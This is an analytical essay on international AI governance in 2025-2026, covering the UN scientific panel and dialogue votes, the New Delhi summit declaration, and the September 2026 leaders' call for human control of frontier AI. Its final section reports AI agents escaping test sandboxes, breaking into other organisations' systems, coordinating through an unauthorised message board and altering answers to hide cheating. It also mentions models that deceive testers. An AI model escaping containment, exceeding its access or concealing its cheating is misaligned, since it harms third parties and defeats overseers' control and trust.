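The General Assembly launched the Dialogue on 25 September at a meeting that, as Klare notes, did not cover military AI. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, warned that rules were not keeping up with the technology and that its benefits were going to a handful of companies and countries. She said in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly* (2025) that the member states had agreed AI was too powerful to leave to "just a privileged few".

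Other speakers were more ambitious. The Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said that the rise of AI was unstoppable but could not be ungovernable, and Spain announced a contribution of three million euros. Costa Rica's foreign minister compared the task to that of the UN's founders, who had to tame the atom. UNRIC reports both speeches. The nuclear comparison sets a high standard, because governments eventually gave an international agency the right to inspect nuclear facilities. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, described a strategy that consisted of the Dialogue, the Panel and a fund to help poorer countries build their own capacity, none of which involves inspections.

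### A vote on forty names

The clearest record of where governments stood is the General Assembly's vote on 12 February 2026 to appoint the 40 experts Guterres had recommended. The United States requested the recorded vote. According to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote.

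The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide the century's economic and strategic competition. The Panel cannot regulate anything, so she was probably objecting to what these bodies might become, or to the UN dealing with AI at all.

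A vote against the Panel is more informative than a vote for it, because the 117 governments that voted for it gave up nothing by appointing experts who are not allowed to tell them what to do. By voting against it, the United States separated itself from most of its friends. The EU's statement welcoming the Panel was also made on behalf of close American partners such as Australia, Canada, South Korea and Israel. The same administration had allowed the creation of the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025, and neither had gained new powers since, so it had evidently decided that its opposition was now worth stating formally.

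The vote may not show what governments thought of the Panel itself, because it was formally on a list of nominees, and a government could object to the list while supporting the Panel. Ukraine did this, abstaining because it thought the Russian nominee was too close to state institutions, including a state-owned bank. The American representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which could mean that Washington would accept a different one. But she also attacked the Dialogue, whose membership was not being voted on, so her objections were not only about the list.

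The British representative urged the Panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted them to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack AI skills and equipment, as a "core issue". The Panel has 40 part-time members and produces one main report a year, so focusing on capacity-building would leave less room for frontier risks.

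### Geneva, July 2026

The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, gives more than 4,200 participants and nearly 170 states. By either count it was far larger than any of the early AI summits. IT-Online reported that Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, hoped it would be AI's "San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945.

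On 25 June, before the Dialogue met in Geneva, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a meeting of partner countries in Washington. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes his alternative as "innovation sovereignty", which countries would pursue through partnerships among free-market economies. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the absence of the United States in Geneva as impossible to ignore. Aneja and Gupta also write that the country chose to stay "outside of or peripheral to" the Dialogue, so some American officials may have been present.

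The absence of the United States mattered more than most other countries' would have. Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, told a session on safety that American institutions had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States also had about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had another 15%. Even if every country present in Geneva had agreed on a limit, most of the models it was meant to cover would have come from a country that rejected the process.

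The Panel presented a preliminary report that its members had written in three months. They warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", either on its own or in the hands of malicious people, and that the technology was outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt. Bengio, one of the Panel's co-chairs, added that tests had shown frontier models could deceive people and recognise when they were being tested. Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports the warnings from both the Panel and Bengio. Scientists appointed by governments were now raising a subject that governments had dropped from their joint statement in Paris.

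Guterres wanted countries to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, and he wanted humans to make every high-stakes decision in justice, healthcare and policing. He also called for data centres to run entirely on renewable energy by 2030. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, led the safety session with Bogantes Zamora. She recalled there that Guterres had also stressed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify them (UN transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*).

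His most concrete request was the AI Child Safety Pledge. Companies would not deploy a system accessible to children without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. They would never let their AI generate sexual images of children, and a system that detected signs of distress in a child would have to stop and connect the child to a person. The ban on sexual images is a proper red line, and independent oversight is a form of verification, but companies can decline to make the pledge.

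Delegates in the safety session had a less demanding goal, which they called interoperability. A facilitator compared national AI rules to electrical plugs, saying countries don't need the same socket as long as travellers have adapters. She said uniform rules were neither realistic nor entirely necessary. But even interoperability is hard to achieve. A representative of the Indian technology company Infosys said his firm had tried to use an AI model to match the requirements of different rulebooks. He said "transparency" meant an explainable model in an international standard, but logs and other evidence in the EU's AI Act.

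Interoperability does not suit red lines, though it is a sensible aim for ordinary products. If one country forbids models that can copy themselves and another allows them, making their rules interoperable will not protect the first country, because a copy made in the second can reach it. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, warned in the same session that developers may move to places with weaker oversight. Yet he too said the aim was to build bridges between different approaches, not to merge them into one.

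### What the outcome contained

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging: AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks; closing the persistent divides in computing power, data and skills will take investment; everyone must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout a system's life; and no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four is a red line or a threshold, and the United States could have accepted most of them without changing any policy.

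Governments' statements in Geneva were no more ambitious. EJIL: Talk! found that governments said very little about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The only theme common to the statements was access to the technology. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, likewise presents the result as a call for inclusive and collaborative governance.

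The two leaders of the safety session went further when writing in their own names. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Bogantes Zamora argue that companies should release new AI systems only after independent tests "against agreed thresholds of what they can do". That would be a threshold with verification. One of the two was a serving minister from Costa Rica, which has no frontier developer and would give up little by accepting it. Still, it is striking that a minister who wanted thresholds co-led the UN's discussion of safety, and the summary does not include them among the points of agreement.

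### A step or a substitute?

Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, argue that researchers documented many of the harms long before Geneva and that the world lacks enforcement rather than discussion. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that need more discussion from harms that are well established, and to set obligations for those harms, including "enforceable red lines". They are right that the Dialogue has no authority to set obligations. Only governments could give it that authority, and they deliberately chose not to.

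The history of climate policy is the best argument for patience. Like the AI Panel, the UN's climate panel had no power to prescribe policy when it began work in 1988. Governments agreed on a framework convention in 1992, followed in 1997 by a protocol with binding limits on rich countries' emissions. The scientists gave negotiators an agreed account of the problem, though they did not make governments act. The AI Panel could do the same for thresholds, which governments at Seoul had promised to work on and then neglected. But the United States never ratified the climate protocol, and global emissions kept rising. The first binding limits also came nine years after the climate panel began work, and the same interval would put limits on AI in 2034.

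For a universal body to be a substitute for limits, it would have to displace something stronger, and there was little to displace. No government was negotiating a treaty on frontier AI in August 2025. The American reaction is also odd if these bodies are only a distraction. A government that wants no limits should be delighted by an annual two-day meeting with no powers, and should send a large delegation. Washington instead voted against the Panel, which suggests that it saw some risk of the talks leading somewhere. (It may also simply dislike the UN, as its vote on the former Soviet republics would suggest.)

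Countries that do support the process are in greater danger of substituting it for action of their own. A middle-sized government can attend every Dialogue, praise the Panel and say it is working on AI safety, without using the powers it already has over what companies may sell in its market. The need for broad agreement makes this worse. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the UN's universality as the source of both its legitimacy and its greatest difficulty, getting beyond the lowest common denominator. Access was what the governments in Geneva could all agree on.

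On balance, the Panel is a small step towards limits, because governments need a shared account of the dangers before they can agree where to set a threshold, and its members produced a blunt account within months. The Dialogue has not yet been a step towards limits, but it could become one on 3 and 4 May 2027, when governments meet again in New York and the co-chairs are supposed to have found some common understandings. The resolution does not prevent the co-chairs from including a threshold. But Finlay and Bogantes Zamora complain that the scientists and diplomats still work separately, with no formal way for the Panel's evidence to enter the negotiations.

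## The New Delhi summit of February 2026

India held the fourth AI summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. Ninety countries endorsed its declaration, including China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. The declaration contains no limit on AI and never uses the word "safety".

### A summit about using AI

Abhishek Singh, who heads the Indian government's AI programme and helped organise the summit, described three goals in Transformer's *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*. India wanted countries to discuss how AI could empower people and promote innovation. It also wanted to present itself as a global supplier of AI services, and it wanted poorer countries to have better access to computing power, data and algorithms. Seven working groups, which the organisers called chakras, prepared the discussions,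 and one group's work included safety.

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, reports that about 600,000 people attended the summit, including 22 heads of state or government. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000 and describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. Companies announced more than $200 billion of investment in India.

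### What the declaration contains

The official text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) is under a thousand words long and contains the word "voluntary" ten times. It has a short passage on each of the seven working groups' subjects. In most of these passages, the endorsers praise what AI could do and then "take note" of some voluntary initiative. Diplomats use "take note" to acknowledge a document without approving of it.

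The endorsers come closest to discussing danger in the passage on security, where they note that understanding AI's "potential security aspects remains important" and recognise the value of secure systems, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. They name no specific dangers. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), an agency report, described the text as cautious about misinformation, surveillance and new pathogens, but the text mentions none of them.

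The summit's working group on Safe and Trusted AI had proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared library of tools for testing AI systems. The declaration called the subject "Secure and Trusted AI" and the library the Trusted AI Commons. Before the summit, the group was also supposed to produce a global governance framework, but the declaration has only a "voluntary guidance note" for the library.

The Paris statement was already thin, and this one is thinner. It drops even the references to the earlier summits, information integrity, market concentration and the UN's panel and dialogue, and no duty in it is firmer than before. Singh and colleagues counted how often safety comes up in each summit's main declaration:

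| Summit | Endorsers | US | UK | China | Mentions of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15 |
| Seoul, 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | 6 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

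Access was the hosts' main theme, and the commitments on it are just as soft. The endorsers only took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is itself voluntary and non-binding. According to Singh and colleagues, 25 countries and organisations endorsed the charter, so most of those that took note of it did not endorse it.

### Who endorsed it

Press counts of endorsers range from 86 to 92, mainly because countries kept joining. India's government held the text back for a day to collect more names and announced 88 on 21 February. Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91. Colombia seems to have joined last, since it is on the ministry's list of 92 but not on an earlier list of 89 in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*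 (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026).

Five of the six parties to the Bletchley Declaration that had not signed the Paris statement endorsed the New Delhi text. Turkey was the exception. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel all endorsed it. No one asked these four governments to accept a limit on AI, and it is hard to think of a limit on a strategic technology that all of them would accept.

China endorsed the declaration but kept a low profile. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American AI policy institute IAPS, reports that a vice minister of science led a smaller delegation than China sent to Paris and mostly repeated old positions. The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, which may largely explain China's low profile.

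### Why Washington could accept this text

On 20 February, the day before India released the declaration, Michael Kratsios gave the American speech. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, repeating more or less what he had told the Security Council. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, welcomed the summits' move from safety to action to impact but suspected the change was mostly cosmetic. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and dismissed climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions". He also told countries not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic", although his own government then endorsed the summit declaration, which was such an effort.

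Brookings suggests that the endorsement may show some American openness to voluntary, non-binding cooperation. The lack of legal force cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the United States refused the Paris statement, which was also non-binding. The content had changed too. According to a Times report cited by RUSI, the Americans had three conditions for the Paris statement: no existential risk, no environmental impacts of AI and no United Nations. The New Delhi text fully meets the first and third. On the second, it has one sentence about AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, which leads to a call for more efficient systems.

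The New Delhi declaration also omits "inclusive", "transparent" and "sustainable", words that had reportedly bothered the Americans in Paris. It does not mention "governance" either. The endorsers call for "further international cooperation" while "respecting national sovereignty", but they say nothing about coordinating rules. This suggests that the United States had objected in Paris to cooperation on governance, and that it will accept a call for cooperation that leaves governance out.

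India made these changes before the summit, not in last-minute bargaining there. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft it circulated on 10 February, is almost identical to the final version. That draft had already been revised, so governments may have negotiated earlier.

The United States also had a commercial reason not to reject the host's main text, because it wanted to sell AI to a market as large as India's. Kratsios promised finance and technical volunteers for countries that buy American AI. He defined sovereignty as owning and using the best available technology, which he described as American. On the same day, the United States and India signed a separate declaration pledging an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

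The current administration will endorse some multilateral texts on AI, but its record so far is not evidence that it would accept a limit. It endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which left governance out, after refusing to endorse a text that made coordinating governance a priority. Paraguay also endorsed the declaration, although nine days before its release, Paraguay and the United States had cast the only votes against appointing the UN's scientific panel.

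Britain's endorsement is more revealing. The New Delhi text has nothing on global governance and only a vague sentence about "security aspects". Britain had criticized the Paris statement on those two subjects, so by its own standard this text was worse. Britain may have wanted to please India, but the most obvious difference from Paris is that this time the United States signed. Britain's endorsement therefore fits much better with the suspicion that it followed the United States in 2025 than with the reasons it gave.

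### What the companies promised

On 19 February the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, 2026). Singh and colleagues count thirteen companies that signed. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists signatories including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI.

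The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and skills. They also promised to improve how they test their models in under-represented languages and cultures. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) called the language promise the first of its kind and credited years of research and advocacy. That promise has some bearing on safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

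Unlike the Seoul commitments, neither New Delhi promise could require a company to stop. A company could keep both by publishing its usage statistics and testing its chatbot in Tamil, and still train any model it liked. IAPS called this a retreat, but added that companies had kept the Seoul promises unevenly. The New Delhi commitments did not cancel the older ones, but Perrigo (2026) noted in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* that the new ones made no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on risk.

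The executives were less relaxed. Sam Altman said the world might be "only a couple of years away from early forms of superintelligence", and Demis Hassabis thought artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. Transformer reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned shortly before the summit that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest models.

### The critics and the hosts' answer

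The red-lines campaign had hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines in New Delhi. None did, and CeSIA, one of the campaign's organisers, gave its assessment a French heading that translates as "seven chakras and zero constraint". At a side event, Cyrus Hodes of AI Safety Connect said that safety kept disappearing from the title of these meetings "and, we fear, from the agenda", according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Safety Connect summit in Delhi focuses on global cooperation, risks*.

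Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the American endorsement as proof that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Stuart Russell was less critical, telling the news agency AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build on them to develop binding law. The earlier summits give little reason to expect this, because governments did not build on the Seoul promise about thresholds, which was much more specific.

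Abhishek Singh, speaking for the hosts, said before the summit that the safety of frontier models was still "on the table", but that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that "over the last two years, the worst has not come true". The last point is a poor argument, because nobody at Bletchley had predicted a catastrophe by 2026, and two years without one from weaker models are little evidence that stronger models will be safe.

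The other answer, about access and development, is better. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) quotes Vaishnaw as saying that everyone had accepted the idea of making AI resources available to all of society. Most developing countries have more immediate reasons to worry about going without AI than about losing control of it. Some safety advocates concede part of the point. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society said the field had not done a good job of bringing poorer countries into the conversation.

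Access to AI and limits on it mostly don't compete. A rule against models that help people build biological weapons would not take a diagnostic tool away from a clinic in Bihar. The two could conflict if limits delayed the best models or made them more expensive, or if rich countries used safety as an excuse to withhold them. A host worried about that could have offered limits in exchange for guaranteed access. The New Delhi declaration includes neither limits nor guaranteed access, which suggests that its vagueness came more from the number of governments involved and the hosts' wish to keep them all in agreement than from a choice of development over safety. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) also attributes the generic language to the size of the group.

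### Would a smaller group agree on more?

Velasco and colleagues had proposed splitting the summit series in two. A core group of countries would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Countries might qualify through their AI capabilities, the leading developers under their jurisdiction, or their expertise and regulation. The leading companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. A wider group would discuss how AI can serve the public. The previous, current and next hosts would plan the agenda together, with a small permanent staff so that each new host did not have to start from nothing.

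Lucia Velasco explained the reasoning to Transformer, saying that an AI superpower has no incentive to discuss national security with a country far behind it in AI development, and that it wouldn't make sense to discuss a model's "rogue behavior" with every government. Velasco and colleagues renewed the proposal in July 2026 because hosts were still setting the agenda as they pleased and the secretariat was still improvised.

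The first two summits are the best evidence for meeting in a small group, because they were smaller and produced more, but they also took place under a different US administration. The G7 is about as small and friendly as such a group can be, and in 2026 the United States would not discuss regulating the AI industry there either. A smaller meeting could stop 90 governments from diluting a limit that the main powers wanted, but it cannot make those powers want a limit.

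Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment argued that nothing forces the United States and China to hold a global conversation, because frontier development happens in the United States, "a little bit in China", and almost nowhere else. If he is right, the core group that matters is those two countries, and they do not need a summit.

Others want to open the meetings further. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* argues that civil society and academics, especially from poorer countries, should help set the agenda and make decisions. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* warns that without them governments will build critical infrastructure on proprietary systems that they cannot audit. A core group that gave seats to the leading companies would increase that risk. Civil society groups ranked binding red lines first after the Paris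 summit, so giving them real influence might produce more demands for limits, though not necessarily more governments willing to accept them.

Some of the suggestions don't depend on who attends. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations* proposes that each summit check progress on earlier promises. Such a check in Paris would have shown that the promised work on thresholds was missing. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) sees more promise in small expert efforts on technical standards and red lines, championed by states such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland. Singh and colleagues see little support for a global watchdog, and suggest that Switzerland explore an international institution, like the physics laboratory CERN, to audit AI models independently. That would provide verification, but auditors would still need a limit to check models against. DFRLab's *From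 Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) had looked to the UN's July dialogue to add the accountability that the declaration lacked, but the dialogue did not add it.

One expert gave Transformer a more modest reason to keep the summits going. If something bad happens around 2029 and everyone agrees that governments must act, the expert said, they will be grateful that a forum already exists.

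### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, seven weeks after the UN's second dialogue in New York. President Guy Parmelin announced it in New Delhi and said it would focus on international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He also urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers would not control AI governance.

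By August the plan sounded less ambitious. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and sets two priorities, prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority brings back a brief reference to safety, but the announcement does not mention international law, thresholds or red lines. The organisers have left the framework open to accommodate new developments, and governments, companies and campaigners can try to influence it at a series of preparatory events.

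Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN until 2025, will lead the preparations for the 2027 summit in Geneva. The Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about six million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes (*Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, and Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the Swiss plan to work with the Emirates. This would give the summits some of the continuity between hosts that they have lacked.

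## The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI and the Security Council debate

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published an appeal for human control of frontier AI. Two days later the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. In New Delhi that February, 90 countries had endorsed a declaration that did not contain the word "safety". Since then, AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' computers, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for a way to slow down. The leaders asked for more in September than governments had at any summit since 2023, but their appeal is not binding, and neither the United States nor China was among the first signatories.

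### The incidents of summer 2026

The best-known incident happened in July, when OpenAI was testing some of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped their sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them away from real computers, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-source AI models. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

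OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents were involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a service programmers use to share code. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

The UN's new scientific panel published a brief on the July incident just as the General Assembly opened in September. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the scientists described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Within about two months of the incident, governments thus had a common account of it.

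The victims also included a government. On 23 September, the day of the Security Council meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed in New York that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. iTnews, the trade publication that published *AI leaders warn UN of security risks* (2026), ran the story under a headline in which the agent had "infiltrated" a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

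These incidents fell short of a full loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. The break-in at Hugging Face ended after five days. But governments worried about loss of control, which had relied mostly on laboratory results and arguments about future models, could now point to actual break-ins. The victims also had no say in the tests. One of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian database, and Australia doesn't regulate how the company evaluates its agents in the United States.

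Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had started phoning other leaders before the Australian disclosure. A week earlier Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, had warned publicly about the speed of development. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), a Norwegian news agency report of 16 September, Støre said that if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products, the government would have stepped in. The comparison is a good one, but the companies he was worried about are in California, where Norway cannot step in as it could at a Norwegian arms maker.

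### The request from inside the industry

Some of the pressure came from employees of companies developing frontier AI, 1,134 of whom published an open letter on 28 July asking for new tools that could slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed.

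The employees wanted the means to make a slowdown possible, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Somebody would have to be able to verify that a slowdown is really happening, and every company would have to come under the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026). The employees also wanted countries to develop the tools together. The reasoning is familiar from arms control. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and a country that slows down alone may lose ground to China, so neither will do it without some way to see that the others have slowed down too.

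On this view, verification has to come before any limit. That is convenient for companies, which can support research on verification without slowing their work, and for governments, which can fund it without regulating anyone. Still, the letter made it harder to argue against limits by claiming that only outsiders and campaigners were worried, because so many of the engineers agreed with them.

### What the leaders asked for

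Støre and the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, launched the appeal together. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text, about 240 words long. The leaders wrote that they had recently seen AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities" and getting into real systems without permission. They were describing events from that summer, whereas governments at Bletchley had warned of harm that might come.

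The leaders' central sentence is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." This looks like a red line on behaviour, since it prohibits something and allows no exceptions, but the leaders did not explain what would count as crossing it. OpenAI's agents spent five days in July violating their instructions. Either that was already a breach, in which case the leaders might have said what should follow, or "control" means something less strict than obedience. The leaders also said that people must develop and use AI in line with international law. Unlike the governments in Paris, they did not confine themselves to civil uses, so their principle also covers weapons.

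Three requests follow, each to a different group.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and strengthen transparency, including by sharing reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
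3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

The first request is the firmest, but it is weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests. The word appears in a list of things that companies should put into their own protocols, and the leaders did not promise to pass a law requiring them to. A company can change its mind about a test it imposes on itself, as Anthropic did in February about one of its own promises. The demand for independent evaluators with real access is the better part of the request, because at Seoul companies had left open whether outsiders would check their work at all.

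Testing before deployment would also not have prevented the incident that made the appeal urgent. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal evaluation, the kind of test that the leaders want every company to carry out. A rule suited to the incident would specify how securely developers must contain a model during testing, and it would apply as soon as the model exists, even if the company never plans to release it. The red-lines campaigners recognized this, and their statement three days later covers models that companies use only internally.

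Incident reporting fits the summer's events much better. If OpenAI had to tell other governments promptly when its agents escaped, a country such as Australia could check its own systems. Governments could also fulfil this request soonest, because it stops nobody from building anything. Deciding which incidents to report is the hard part. Any sensible definition would include the break-in at Hugging Face, but an agent that leaves its sandbox, touches nothing and returns is a borderline case, and companies that want to avoid bad publicity have a reason to exclude it.

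The third request is the most important for the question of limits. Ministers at Seoul had promised to work on thresholds, then let the promise lapse in Paris. Now heads of government mentioned thresholds again, along with an institution to verify what companies and countries do. But if a model crossed a threshold, the only consequence would be a meeting at which states would decide what to do, if anything. The leaders also ask countries only to explore creating the institution. They say it should "enable" verification, which could mean sending inspectors or publishing a handbook.

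On the five questions that apply to any text of this kind, the Call does better than the summit declarations but worse than the 2025 red-lines letter. It refers to thresholds but sets none. It is fairly precise about what evaluators need and vague about everything else. It addresses governments and UN member states, including those that signed it, but places no legal duty on them, and nobody will check whether the signatories follow it. What they gave up by signing varies by signatory.

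### Who signed, and whether Britain did

The first list has 22 names. Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries. The Finnish press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), gives the same total, 22 leaders from 20 countries. Press counts are higher partly because the leaders left the text open for others to join. Working from the Dutch government's publication a day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The red-lines campaigners were soon writing of more than 27 heads of state and government. (Three of the first signatories, for Bahrain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, were foreign ministers.)

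The 20 countries are Norway, Finland, Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Half of them had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Kenya and South Africa are perhaps among them because the leaders had addressed access as well as danger, saying that oversight must not make the benefits of AI more unequal between countries. The appeal guarantees neither limits nor access, but it covers both in one text, which the New Delhi declaration did not.

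Turkey signed the Bletchley declaration, did not sign the ones in Paris or New Delhi, and then signed the September 2026 call, which asks for more than either of those. It probably had some reason other than a dislike of limits for not signing the two summit declarations.

The United States and China were not among the first signatories. Neither were the four countries that have hosted an AI summit (Britain, South Korea, France and India) or Switzerland, which hosts the next one.

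Britain signed the main text when the United States did, at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, and stayed out when the United States did, in Paris and now here. But other countries' absences are a reason not to read too much into this pattern. France was also missing, and it is not suspected of following Washington on AI. Sweden, the only Nordic country not on the list, had held a general election eight days earlier, so its absence may have had a mundane explanation.

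Other British statements that autumn were closer to the Call. The foreign secretary told the Security Council two days later that countries would get the full benefit of AI only with regulation in place. On 12 November Britain and Norway issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance. Britain evidently has no objection to discussing governance with Norway, which co-wrote the Call. When Britain refused to sign the Paris statement in 2025, it complained that the text was unclear on global governance and weak on national security. The Call proposes an institution for global governance and describes break-ins that bear on national security, so Britain's objections to the Paris statement would have been reasons to sign the Call.

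Signing required almost no sacrifice from Iceland or Moldova, which have no frontier developer and few dealings with one. It required slightly more from close American allies such as Australia, Canada and Germany, which publicly asked for an international institution even though the US government had said all year that it rejected global governance of AI. Their sacrifice was small, but it was more than any government made by endorsing the declaration in New Delhi.

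### The Security Council meets

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to convene the meeting on the 23rd. The Council had discussed AI before, including a year earlier, but mostly in relation to peace and security in general. France therefore had to explain why a body that deals with threats to peace should take up the safety of commercial products. According to the Center on International Cooperation's summary, France argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

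The Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, which the General Assembly and the Global Dialogue cannot do. But any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a limit, and the United States and China host most of the companies that a limit would restrict.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke first, as guests. Bengio said the agents had broken out of their test environments, worked together to attack other computers and altered answers to hide that they had cheated. He told the ambassadors that a person who did the same would have committed crimes. He acknowledged that many people regard the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the evidence.

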